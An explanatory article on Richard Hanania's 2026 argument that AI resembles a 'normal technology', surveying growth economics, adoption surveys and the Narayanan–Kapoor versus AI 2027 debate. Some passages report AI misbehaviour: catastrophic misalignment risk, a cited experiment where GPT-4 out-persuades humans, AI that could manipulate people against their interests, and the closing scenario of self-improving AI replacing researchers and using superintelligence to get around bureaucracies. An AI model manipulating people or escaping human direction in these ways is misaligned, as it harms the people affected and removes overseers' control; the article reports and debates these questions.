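# Richard Hanania's Argument That AI Looks More Like a Normal Technology

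## What Hanania claims, and the debate he enters

In November 2026 the American political commentator Richard Hanania published an essay arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) looks more like a normal technology. He publishes his essays in a Substack newsletter under his own name. He argues that people who forecast rapid improvement in AI systems have been right, but that the transformative economic effects one might expect from such improvement, including much faster growth and mass job loss, have not appeared.

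Either part alone would be unremarkable. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can easily explain a quiet economy, since nobody gains much from systems that do less than their makers promise. Someone who accepts the forecasts of rapid improvement has given up most of that explanation and needs another. Firms may take years to learn how to use a new tool, most valuable work may contain some step that AI still cannot perform, or the large effects may be on their way but not yet visible in the statistics. The first of these explanations fits the word "normal" well and the last does not, but both could produce similar figures for 2026.

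The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use it to mean a technology that may transform society but spreads at the pace of earlier ones and stays under human control. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so someone can call AI normal in their sense and still think it will be one of the most important inventions of the century.

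Other writers noticed the same mismatch between AI's capabilities and its effects before Hanania did. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, looked back at a 2021 essay in which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like each year up to 2026. They judged his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about its social impact considerably weaker. The following May the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was normal and noted that economic growth was about average and unemployment under 5 percent. A month before Hanania's essay, Pethokoukis (2026) published *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, whose title sums up most of its argument. AI systems kept improving throughout those fourteen months, which made the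 lack of visible economic effects harder to explain by the end.

### Capability, diffusion and growth

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Testers usually report it as a score. In November 2026, for instance, Google's model Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026). Many forecasts of AI progress are about results like these. Nobody could work out from Neon's score how many firms use the model or what they gain from it.

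Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits, including the reorganisation that people have to go through before they benefit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, divides the path from laboratory to society into stages:

- Invention yields methods and capabilities. Narayanan's example is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.
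- Innovation turns a capability into a product, such as a code editor with AI inside it.
- Diffusion starts with early adopters, for example individuals who make simple apps with AI, and goes on to adaptation, where Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation.

He warns on a later slide that evaluating a model does not show whether the products are useful. A model can score higher on every index while the later stages barely change. Rapid improvement comes at the start of this path and faster growth at the end, so the first can occur without the second.

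Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and "growth" in this debate means the growth of GDP after inflation. Productivity relates that output to what went into making it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and a simple identity ties it to GDP:

GDP = hours worked × output per hour

The growth rate of GDP is therefore roughly the growth rate of hours plus the growth rate of labour productivity. If AI let employers cut a tenth of all working hours while GDP stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 11 percent (1 divided by 0.9). If everyone instead worked the same hours and AI raised the value of what they produced by a tenth, GDP and productivity would both rise by 10 percent. Faster growth and mass job loss are different predictions, and either could come true without the other, but if AI caused either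 in this way, productivity should rise. That makes productivity a better guide to whether AI is changing the economy than GDP or unemployment alone.

A second measure, total factor productivity, is output per unit of all inputs combined, including labour, machines and buildings. A firm that buys twice as many computers may get more from each hour of work just because it has more computers. Total factor productivity excludes the gain from the extra equipment and leaves the gain from better methods. The distinction matters for AI because companies spend heavily on data centres. Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment in the year of construction, before any customer has become more productive.

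A reasonable threshold for calling AI transformative is a change in growth or employment far outside recent experience, such as growth above 10 percent a year. Forecasters usually expect the American economy to grow by about 2 percent a year over the medium run. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published three scenarios, which the economist Diane Coyle discusses alongside some history in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Growth is 2.4 percent a year in the "modest" scenario and 5.4 percent in the "substantial" one. In the "extreme" scenario, growth is 15.4 percent and unemployment is 12 percent overall and 18 percent among "cognitive" workers.

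Because growth compounds, these rates differ more than they seem to. An economy growing at 2.4 percent takes 29 years to double. At 5.4 percent it takes 13 years, and at 15.4 percent a little under five. Coyle writes that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent. She likens the extreme scenario to the sustained growth that turned China from a poor agricultural country into a high-technology economy over a quarter of a century.

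These comparisons show that the word "normal" covers a wide range of growth rates. Narayanan and Kapoor give the internet as an example of a normal technology, and the American economy grew at around 5 percent while the internet spread. Growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario is barely higher than that. Growth could more than double from its usual rate without contradicting the "normal" view, though most people living through it would call it a boom. Hanania's observation that transformative effects are missing is a modest claim in this sense, because it would still hold in an economy that AI was visibly speeding up.

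Coyle criticizes such scenarios too, arguing that most economic studies of AI focus on how much more the economy could supply and seldom address what people would want the extra output for, although growth reflects the satisfaction of needs and wants. If she is right, a forecast that goes straight from capability to GDP leaves out demand as well as diffusion.

### Two camps, and a wider split

The debate has two reference points, both from April 2025. In one, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they say treat it as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent (more capable than people at nearly everything). They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. The other is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group in California. According to Prospect's *Artificial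 intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), its central prediction is that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will be better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and that an arms race between the United States and China will follow.

*Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two documents on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that *AI 2027* only makes predictions and that its writers do not endorse the choices in their story, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mix forecasts with policies they think governments can and should adopt. The slow transition they describe is therefore partly a recommendation. This makes their forecasts harder to check against the economy, since a government could bring about a fast transition by ignoring their advice.

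Hanania's two-part claim partly agrees with each camp. He argues that the people who expected fast technical progress, Kokotajlo prominent among them, were right. The economic half is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But the same comparison lists the view that current capabilities will turn out to be overblown among the ideas behind their long timeline. Anyone who accepts the forecasts of rapid improvement can rely less on that idea and has to rely more on slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two pictures is hard to find.

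The two camps reflect an older division between professions. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a self-described sceptic about radical change discusses a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham, who collected forecasts of AI's economic impact and sorted the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". The two groups have disagreed for years and stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. The essay suggests that they differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they start from. An economist who starts from a long record of steady growth will want a lot of evidence before expecting a break in it.

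AI experts as a group, though, did not promise upheaval by now. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). Pethokoukis reports that roughly four in five respondents in each group expected little difference between the world of 2026 and the world at the end of 2030. An economy that AI has not transformed by late 2026 is therefore consistent with what most respondents believed.

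It also does not refute *AI 2027*, whose deadline for agents that outdo people at nearly everything had not arrived when Hanania wrote. Expectations of rapid progress were also strong that month. Two days before Hanania published another essay on AI, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or AIs capable of all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that they might not. The missing effects do count against forecasters who predicted large social or economic change by a date that has now passed.

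### Three claims that run together easily

"AI is a normal technology" can mean at least three things: that AI has had small economic effects so far, that its effects will stay small for years to come, or that it is not dangerous. Of these, Hanania's two-part argument includes only the first. The other two need separate arguments.

Statisticians can mostly answer whether AI's effects have been small so far, but the absence of mass unemployment has more than one possible cause. *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper by Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the people who argue about AI and work into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect continued jumps in AI's usefulness and fairly seamless adoption. The patient expect the limits of current methods to slow progress, and brittle systems, invented answers and the difficulty of reorganising companies to slow adoption.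 The excited think AI will make the economy so much richer that demand for human-centred work rises. Both the excited and the patient would predict low unemployment, the excited because AI is doing a great deal and the patient because it is doing little. Growth figures could help distinguish between these explanations, but employment figures cannot. Hanania's first point, that forecasters were right about AI improving rapidly, also counts against the part of the patient case that rests on a technical slowdown.

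The claim about the coming years is a forecast, and the record supports it only if there is some reason to think the future will resemble the past. Narayanan offers one reason, slow diffusion, and also says when it would stop applying. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's, so he does not use "normal" to mean that work in twenty years will look much as it does now.

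In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can. The blogger calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs remain if AI can do everything better than people, and that some remain if it can't. Theahura sees no reason to expect a limit, and proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing any task AI still can't do, then training the next model on the recordings.

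This argument has force as a prediction of the eventual outcome, though an economist would object that people might still pay for human work because a human does it. But it leaves out too much to describe the next several years. Two people could agree that AI will eventually do everything and disagree by decades about when employers will have reorganized around it. Someone who expects AI to cover all human abilities in 2035 has no particular reason to expect unusual employment figures in 2026. So the argument does not weaken the first of the three claims, and it weakens the second only when someone adds dates.

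Danger is a separate matter. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens (2026) grants that they may be nearly right about the labour market but holds that the labour market is not the question. She worries about how far governance and technical safety work lag behind. The version of the reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, says that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. That seems correct, so slow economic change alone cannot show that AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's full sense, which includes human control.

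In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) summarizes the view of people worried about AI as the belief that capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had challenged the worriers to name investments that would pay off if they were right. Yglesias replied that the advice he had heard from them was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He argues that the acceleration matters most for investors, and that the worriers and the extreme optimists agree about it. Hanania's concession that the capability forecasts came true therefore gives some support to the worriers' first premise. The weak economic response is evidence against that premise if "transformative" is meant economically. It is much weaker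 evidence against the danger of a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, since that harm would need only one user and no prior change in GDP.

The public has been making the same separation. *Roundup #89* (Noah Smith, 2026) cites Echelon Insights polls showing that Americans worried mostly about their jobs early in 2026 and by October worried more that AI was becoming too powerful for humans to control. Many of them would presumably remain just as uneasy even if they accepted that the job losses have not come.

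Hanania published a second essay that month, on control, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, published on 21 November, Hanania (2026) replied to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had imagined a future in which AI goes well, nobody dies and wealth grows beyond anything in history, and had found it rather bleak for most people. Hanania calls her a good journalist and says the piece annoyed him; his subtitle is "Stop demanding the impossible". In the future Piper describes, GDP rises a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. A hundredfold rise would take about 32 years at the 15.4 percent annual growth of Anthropic's extreme scenario, and about 194 years at 2.4 percent. The two are arguing over what people would be owed in such a world, which they can do without expecting it soon, so the exchange is no evidence that Hanania has changed his mind about the economy.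 His title does fit awkwardly with the phrase "normal technology", which for Narayanan and Kapoor implies that people stay in charge.

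## The case that AI is a normal technology

Hanania argues from what has happened in the economy so far. Narayanan and Kapoor, who made their case nineteen months earlier, argued from how technologies spread. They call their view a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Their median outcome is slow change over decades, though they put no probabilities on it and don't claim that progress will stop after that.

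### Why each stage has its own speed

In the slides that accompany the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, counting early adoption and later adaptation separately. For each stage, they give a way to measure progress and the factors that slow it.

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
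| Products | Uplift studies (how much better people work with the tool) | The "last mile" of engineering; unreliable performance |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

The brake on methods looks the weakest of these in late 2026, because AI systems have kept improving quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reproduces their argument for it. They noted that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade, and a study of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in crowded fields. They had also said that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to their conclusion, since both benefits and harms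 come from use.

Turning a model into a product takes further work. The essay's example is the recommender system that picks posts on social media. The model inside it has grown more general over the years, yet engineers still write about a million lines of code around it. oliviahelens answers that this part of the essay is already out of date, because some companies now write very little code by hand and AI wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. She is probably right about software. But writing the code is only part of fitting a system to a hospital's records or a bank's approval rules, and faster coding speeds up the rest only indirectly.

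Invention also depends on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models have largely used up what they can learn from the internet and now have to learn by doing, which requires people to let them act. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them on harder roads only after showing that they were safe on easier ones. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades reflect how much data the machines needed, and better machines may need less. This is a fair point about learning, but regulators would still have to decide how many miles without an accident are enough.

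Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test under all the conditions in which they may be used. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation adds further delay. The American Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems.

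The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months buying a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, and the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures differ mostly because the questions were different. The AI Futures Project does show that professionals can get around slow institutions. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may give better care without seeing more patients, and economic statistics would capture little of that improvement.

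### Why test scores mislead

Benchmarks measure the first stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why benchmarks predict usefulness poorly. One is construct validity: a test may not measure what people think it measures. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. Much legal work is information processing, such as summarising, translating and searching documents. Crafting an argument or interpreting a statute takes judgement, which exams measure less well.

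They extend the point to radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, since no particular skill at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain the growth.

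Reliability is the other problem. A system that can do a task may not get it right every time, and the chance of failure grows with the length of the work. If an AI agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a job has ten steps that all have to be right, it finishes about 60 percent of jobs correctly (0.95 to the tenth power). Someone then has to find the 40 percent that went wrong. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard describes a February 2026 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

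This argument weakens as tests become more like real work, and a system reliable enough for long jobs would remove half of it. It still explains why higher test scores are poor evidence that more customers are satisfied.

### Electrification, with dates

The historical model for this is the electrification of factories. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Let's not wait 50 years* (2017), which retells an account by the economist Tim Harford, Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. A year after that, the first electric motors were driving manufacturing machinery. Engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s. Yet electricity supplied only 5 percent of power in 1900, 53 percent in 1920 and 78 percent in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*.

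The wait came from the way steam-age factories were laid out. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts and pulleys carried the power to the machines, which had to stand within the shaft's reach. Owners who first bought electricity usually just replaced the engine with one big motor, so they gained little. Factories then adopted the "group drive", in which a smaller motor ran each cluster of machines. *AI's three stage revolution* describes how this let owners run clusters on their own schedules, switch off idle ones, and keep a single breakdown from stopping the whole plant. The shafts and belts remained until every machine had its own motor, which let engineers remove the shafts and design the building around the flow of materials.

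Productivity rose strongly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first motors. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this lag. Today's counterpart to the early use of motors would be a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else. If ChatGPT's release in late 2022 corresponds to the first sale of power in 1882, then late 2026 corresponds to 1886, which is too early to expect much effect.

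That comparison depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology, and on whether a firm has to rebuild as much for AI as a manufacturer did for electricity. A factory owner needed new motors, new wiring and often a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access to new AI systems has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think the remaining obstacles are the ones that take a long time to overcome. American air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

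The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good example because studying it helped economists anticipate the delayed payoff from information technology. He would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies behind it, and the boom from information technology ended disappointingly early. Neither fits a simple rule that a major invention brings a large rise in productivity after a delay. A slow start for AI could therefore be followed by a long boom, a short one, or little or none.

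### If AI keeps improving

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, but many readers took their essay as a bet that AI progress would slow down. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, and in their guide the following month they called this surge strange. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

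Hanania's position is close to this, but he gives more credit to the forecasters of rapid improvement, who he thinks have been right in general. Although Narayanan and Kapoor praise Kokotajlo's technical predictions, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

oliviahelens says both predictions are already failing. She cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and trail superforecasters by about 20 percent, with parity projected for mid-2027. On persuasion she cites a 2025 experiment in which the older model GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the other person, was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates. A gap that is closing has not closed, and winning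 a debate is easier than getting someone to harm themselves. Even so, the trend runs against Narayanan and Kapoor here, and anyone who shares Hanania's view of the capability forecasts should hesitate to lean on such limits.

In other respects, Hanania's two-part claim is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. It contains no mechanism, no timescale of decades and no policy proposals. It is also easier to refute, since a burst of growth or a wave of layoffs in 2027 would contradict it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their thesis is that a long causal chain connects AI capability to impact, and that anyone who shares this view subscribes to the thesis. They admit that many readers find it almost tautological.

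A thesis that weak is consistent with nearly any figures, so the quiet economy of 2026 does little to confirm it. Its timescale is the part that evidence could contradict. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong, and entirely wrong, if AI achieves the self-improvement their opponents expect.

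### How far adoption has gone

The premise of slow adoption is easier to check. The U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did in late 2025.

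In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to ask whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", a change that the Federal Reserve (2026) flags in its chart of the series. The share answering yes jumped to about 18 percent, largely because it now included firms that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts. So there is no current figure for use in production that is comparable with the old one.

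Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the round that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the rise came after spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 17 to 20 percent between December and early May.

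Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with payment records from Ramp, a corporate spending company, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey that asks individuals about their own use.

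| Source | Who | When | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied (Census) | American businesses | Sept–Oct 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison (Census) | American businesses with 250 or more employees | Average of six rounds to Oct 2026 | The same | 40.7% |
| Benaich (Ramp) | More than 85,000 American businesses | Sept 2026 | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
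| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries | Published Feb 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Benaich (McKinsey) | 1,719 respondents, 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Allen | American individuals | Nov 2025 | Generative AI for work | About 41% |

Much of the spread comes from which businesses each source covers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars. Ramp's records cover only the businesses in its own sample, so FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result when it says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. The Census survey represents the whole country but counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports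 that the 18 percent of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 accounted for 32 percent of employment.

Firms have also become good at predicting their own use of AI, and recent adoption has not surged beyond their expectations. In late 2023 they expected their use to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reports from a paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis.

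None of these shares measures how much people use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think matters more. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access, from diffusion, which changes what people do. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. They estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. In the newer survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. That is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week, close to electricity's share of power in 1900.

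Hours of use are becoming a worse guide, however, because a person may spend five minutes instructing an agent that then works alone all afternoon. Changes to a product can also change habits faster than the theory suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically within weeks after OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the model automatically.

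The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor more on how deeply firms use AI than on how many firms use it. If the Census share kept rising at its recent rate of about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Electricity took almost four decades from Edison's first stations to supply half of factory power. The two measures differ, since a firm counts as an AI user if it used AI once in two weeks, while electricity's share of power measures how much work it did. The claim about decades depends on AI's share of work, which no survey yet measures.

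### Personal computers or smartphones?

Whether this is slow depends on the comparison. The 2024 survey also found that generative AI had reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the personal computer had reached 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the fact that computers cost far more than chatbots, which are cheap or free. They think that AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer once these differences are taken into account.

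oliviahelens calls the personal computer the wrong comparison. She would use smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years, and she notes that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into their own systems. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours matter so much in the first place. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy out of a chatbot in one sitting.

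A popular chart used to argue against this view shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a social network is of little use until a person's friends have joined, so it grows slowly at first, whereas a chatbot is useful from the first day. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

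Smartphones and social media are the better guide to how fast individuals will adopt AI, because a person can decide alone to use them. Hanania's question is when output per worker will rise, and they are a poor guide to that. The computer and the electric motor are closer comparisons, because firms had to rearrange work around them.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) focuses on how people adopt tools rather than on the race between curves. In remarks to a conference of historians, published on 19 November, two days before Hanania's essay on control, he called adoption patterns so far "totally normal, and boring even". Drawing on decades of sociology, he describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. In his account, hype gets people to experiment. Early adopters show what a tool can do, and others try it but keep it only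 if it works for them, because people trust their experience more than the hype. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and its price has fallen. When managers impose a tool on their staff, he treats the managers as the adopters.

Vinsel considers the tools plainly useful for historical research. His account describes the order of events better than their speed, and he offers no figures. If people adopt a tool once its usefulness is obvious, they should adopt one that improves every few months sooner than one that stays the same, so AI adoption could follow an ordinary process and still be unusually fast.

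Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI already feels so fast because new abilities reach everyone at once, so each person has to decide right away whether to use them, even if the answer is usually no. In the 1990s, by contrast, people heard about the internet, waited for prices to fall, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a modem years later.

### Does "normal" fit?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most human work eventually to consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI, a change they compare to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined nearly all work. Some readers thought Narayanan went further in an interview and described AI that could make most big decisions for chief executives. These readers object that such a system would be close to general human intelligence and that "normal" is the wrong word for it. Others answer that a collection of narrow tools might give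 the same advice.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI spreads easily because it is abnormal. Ordinary workers could never have installed and run the statistical models of the 2010s, but they can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Prospect raises a different difficulty. Engineers do not program large AI systems in the traditional way, so their behavior raises questions that an electric motor's does not. When Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, began inserting a "white genocide" conspiracy theory into its answers in 2025, outsiders could not tell whether someone had given it a bad instruction or its own explanation was false.

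Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point about the word "normal". They write in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled their opposition to the idea of AI as a superintelligence. They mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The objection about chief executives is much weaker on that reading, because it concerns how strange AI may become, and Narayanan and Kapoor never promised that it would stay familiar. The objection about unpredictable systems still applies, because it bears directly on how people should treat them.

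### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals follow from the same view. If harm comes through use, people can limit it at many points between the laboratory and the user, so governments need not rely solely on controlling what laboratories build. They call this approach resilience. It includes protecting a free press and fair labour markets, and investing in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, open data and energy supply. They want governments to encourage diffusion while avoiding both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy.

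They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping advanced AI in a few hands. They argue that it would concentrate power in governments and large companies, and that any shock would come more suddenly because society would have had less practice with the technology. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review new work, infers that laws passed now against the catastrophic harms of a future general AI would address the wrong problems.

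Critics dispute how Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. oliviahelens thinks nuclear war is a closer parallel, because the danger from AI depends on billions of future choices about how to use it, which no measurement can resolve in advance. She adds that a small probability of an enormous loss can still deserve priority. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to reject poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors, but she replies that companies in a race have reason to tolerate errors.

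Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction is conditional, since they argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A government that is unsure also has to ask how much worse than restriction resilience alone would be if AI turns out not to be normal, and how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities. Oliviahelens allows that resilience may be the right policy for other reasons, since a dangerous technology makes it more urgent to build defences quickly. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agreed about.

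## The case that the large effects are still to come

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI would prove them wrong, and their best-known opponents think such AI is close. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In its 2025 reply, it expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. If such AI is close, the small economic effects seen in 2026 show how people adopt AI they still have to direct, and are poor evidence about AI that can direct itself.

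### How the loop would work

The group and its members describe a sequence roughly like this:

1. Researchers at an AI company use its models to write code, so they get through experiments faster.
2. The models improve until the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this an "automated coder".
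3. The models take over the rest of the research, including the choice of experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, speak of a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.
4. Those AI researchers build better AI researchers, and eventually AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.
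5. People put that AI to work outside the laboratory.

Whether the fourth step leads to runaway growth depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research and takes a year to double its own research speed. If each further doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and any number of doublings would fit into two years, though physical limits would eventually stop them. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, each takes a year. If each needs three times as much, each takes longer than the last. Two people who agree about today's research speed can therefore still disagree wildly about 2028, because they expect research to get harder at different rates.

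The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly arise between a product and its users, and the early steps of the loop have no outside users. AI companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use their newest models themselves. The AI Futures Project's scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The group cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A company with superintelligence could use it to get around other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group concedes that adoption in industry would be harder, especially where it requires building robots and refitting factories.

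This answers the electrification comparison well for research, since an AI company can use a better model without rebuilding a factory. It is much weaker for hospitals and factories, where the group relies on superintelligence to solve problems that nobody has yet seen it solve.

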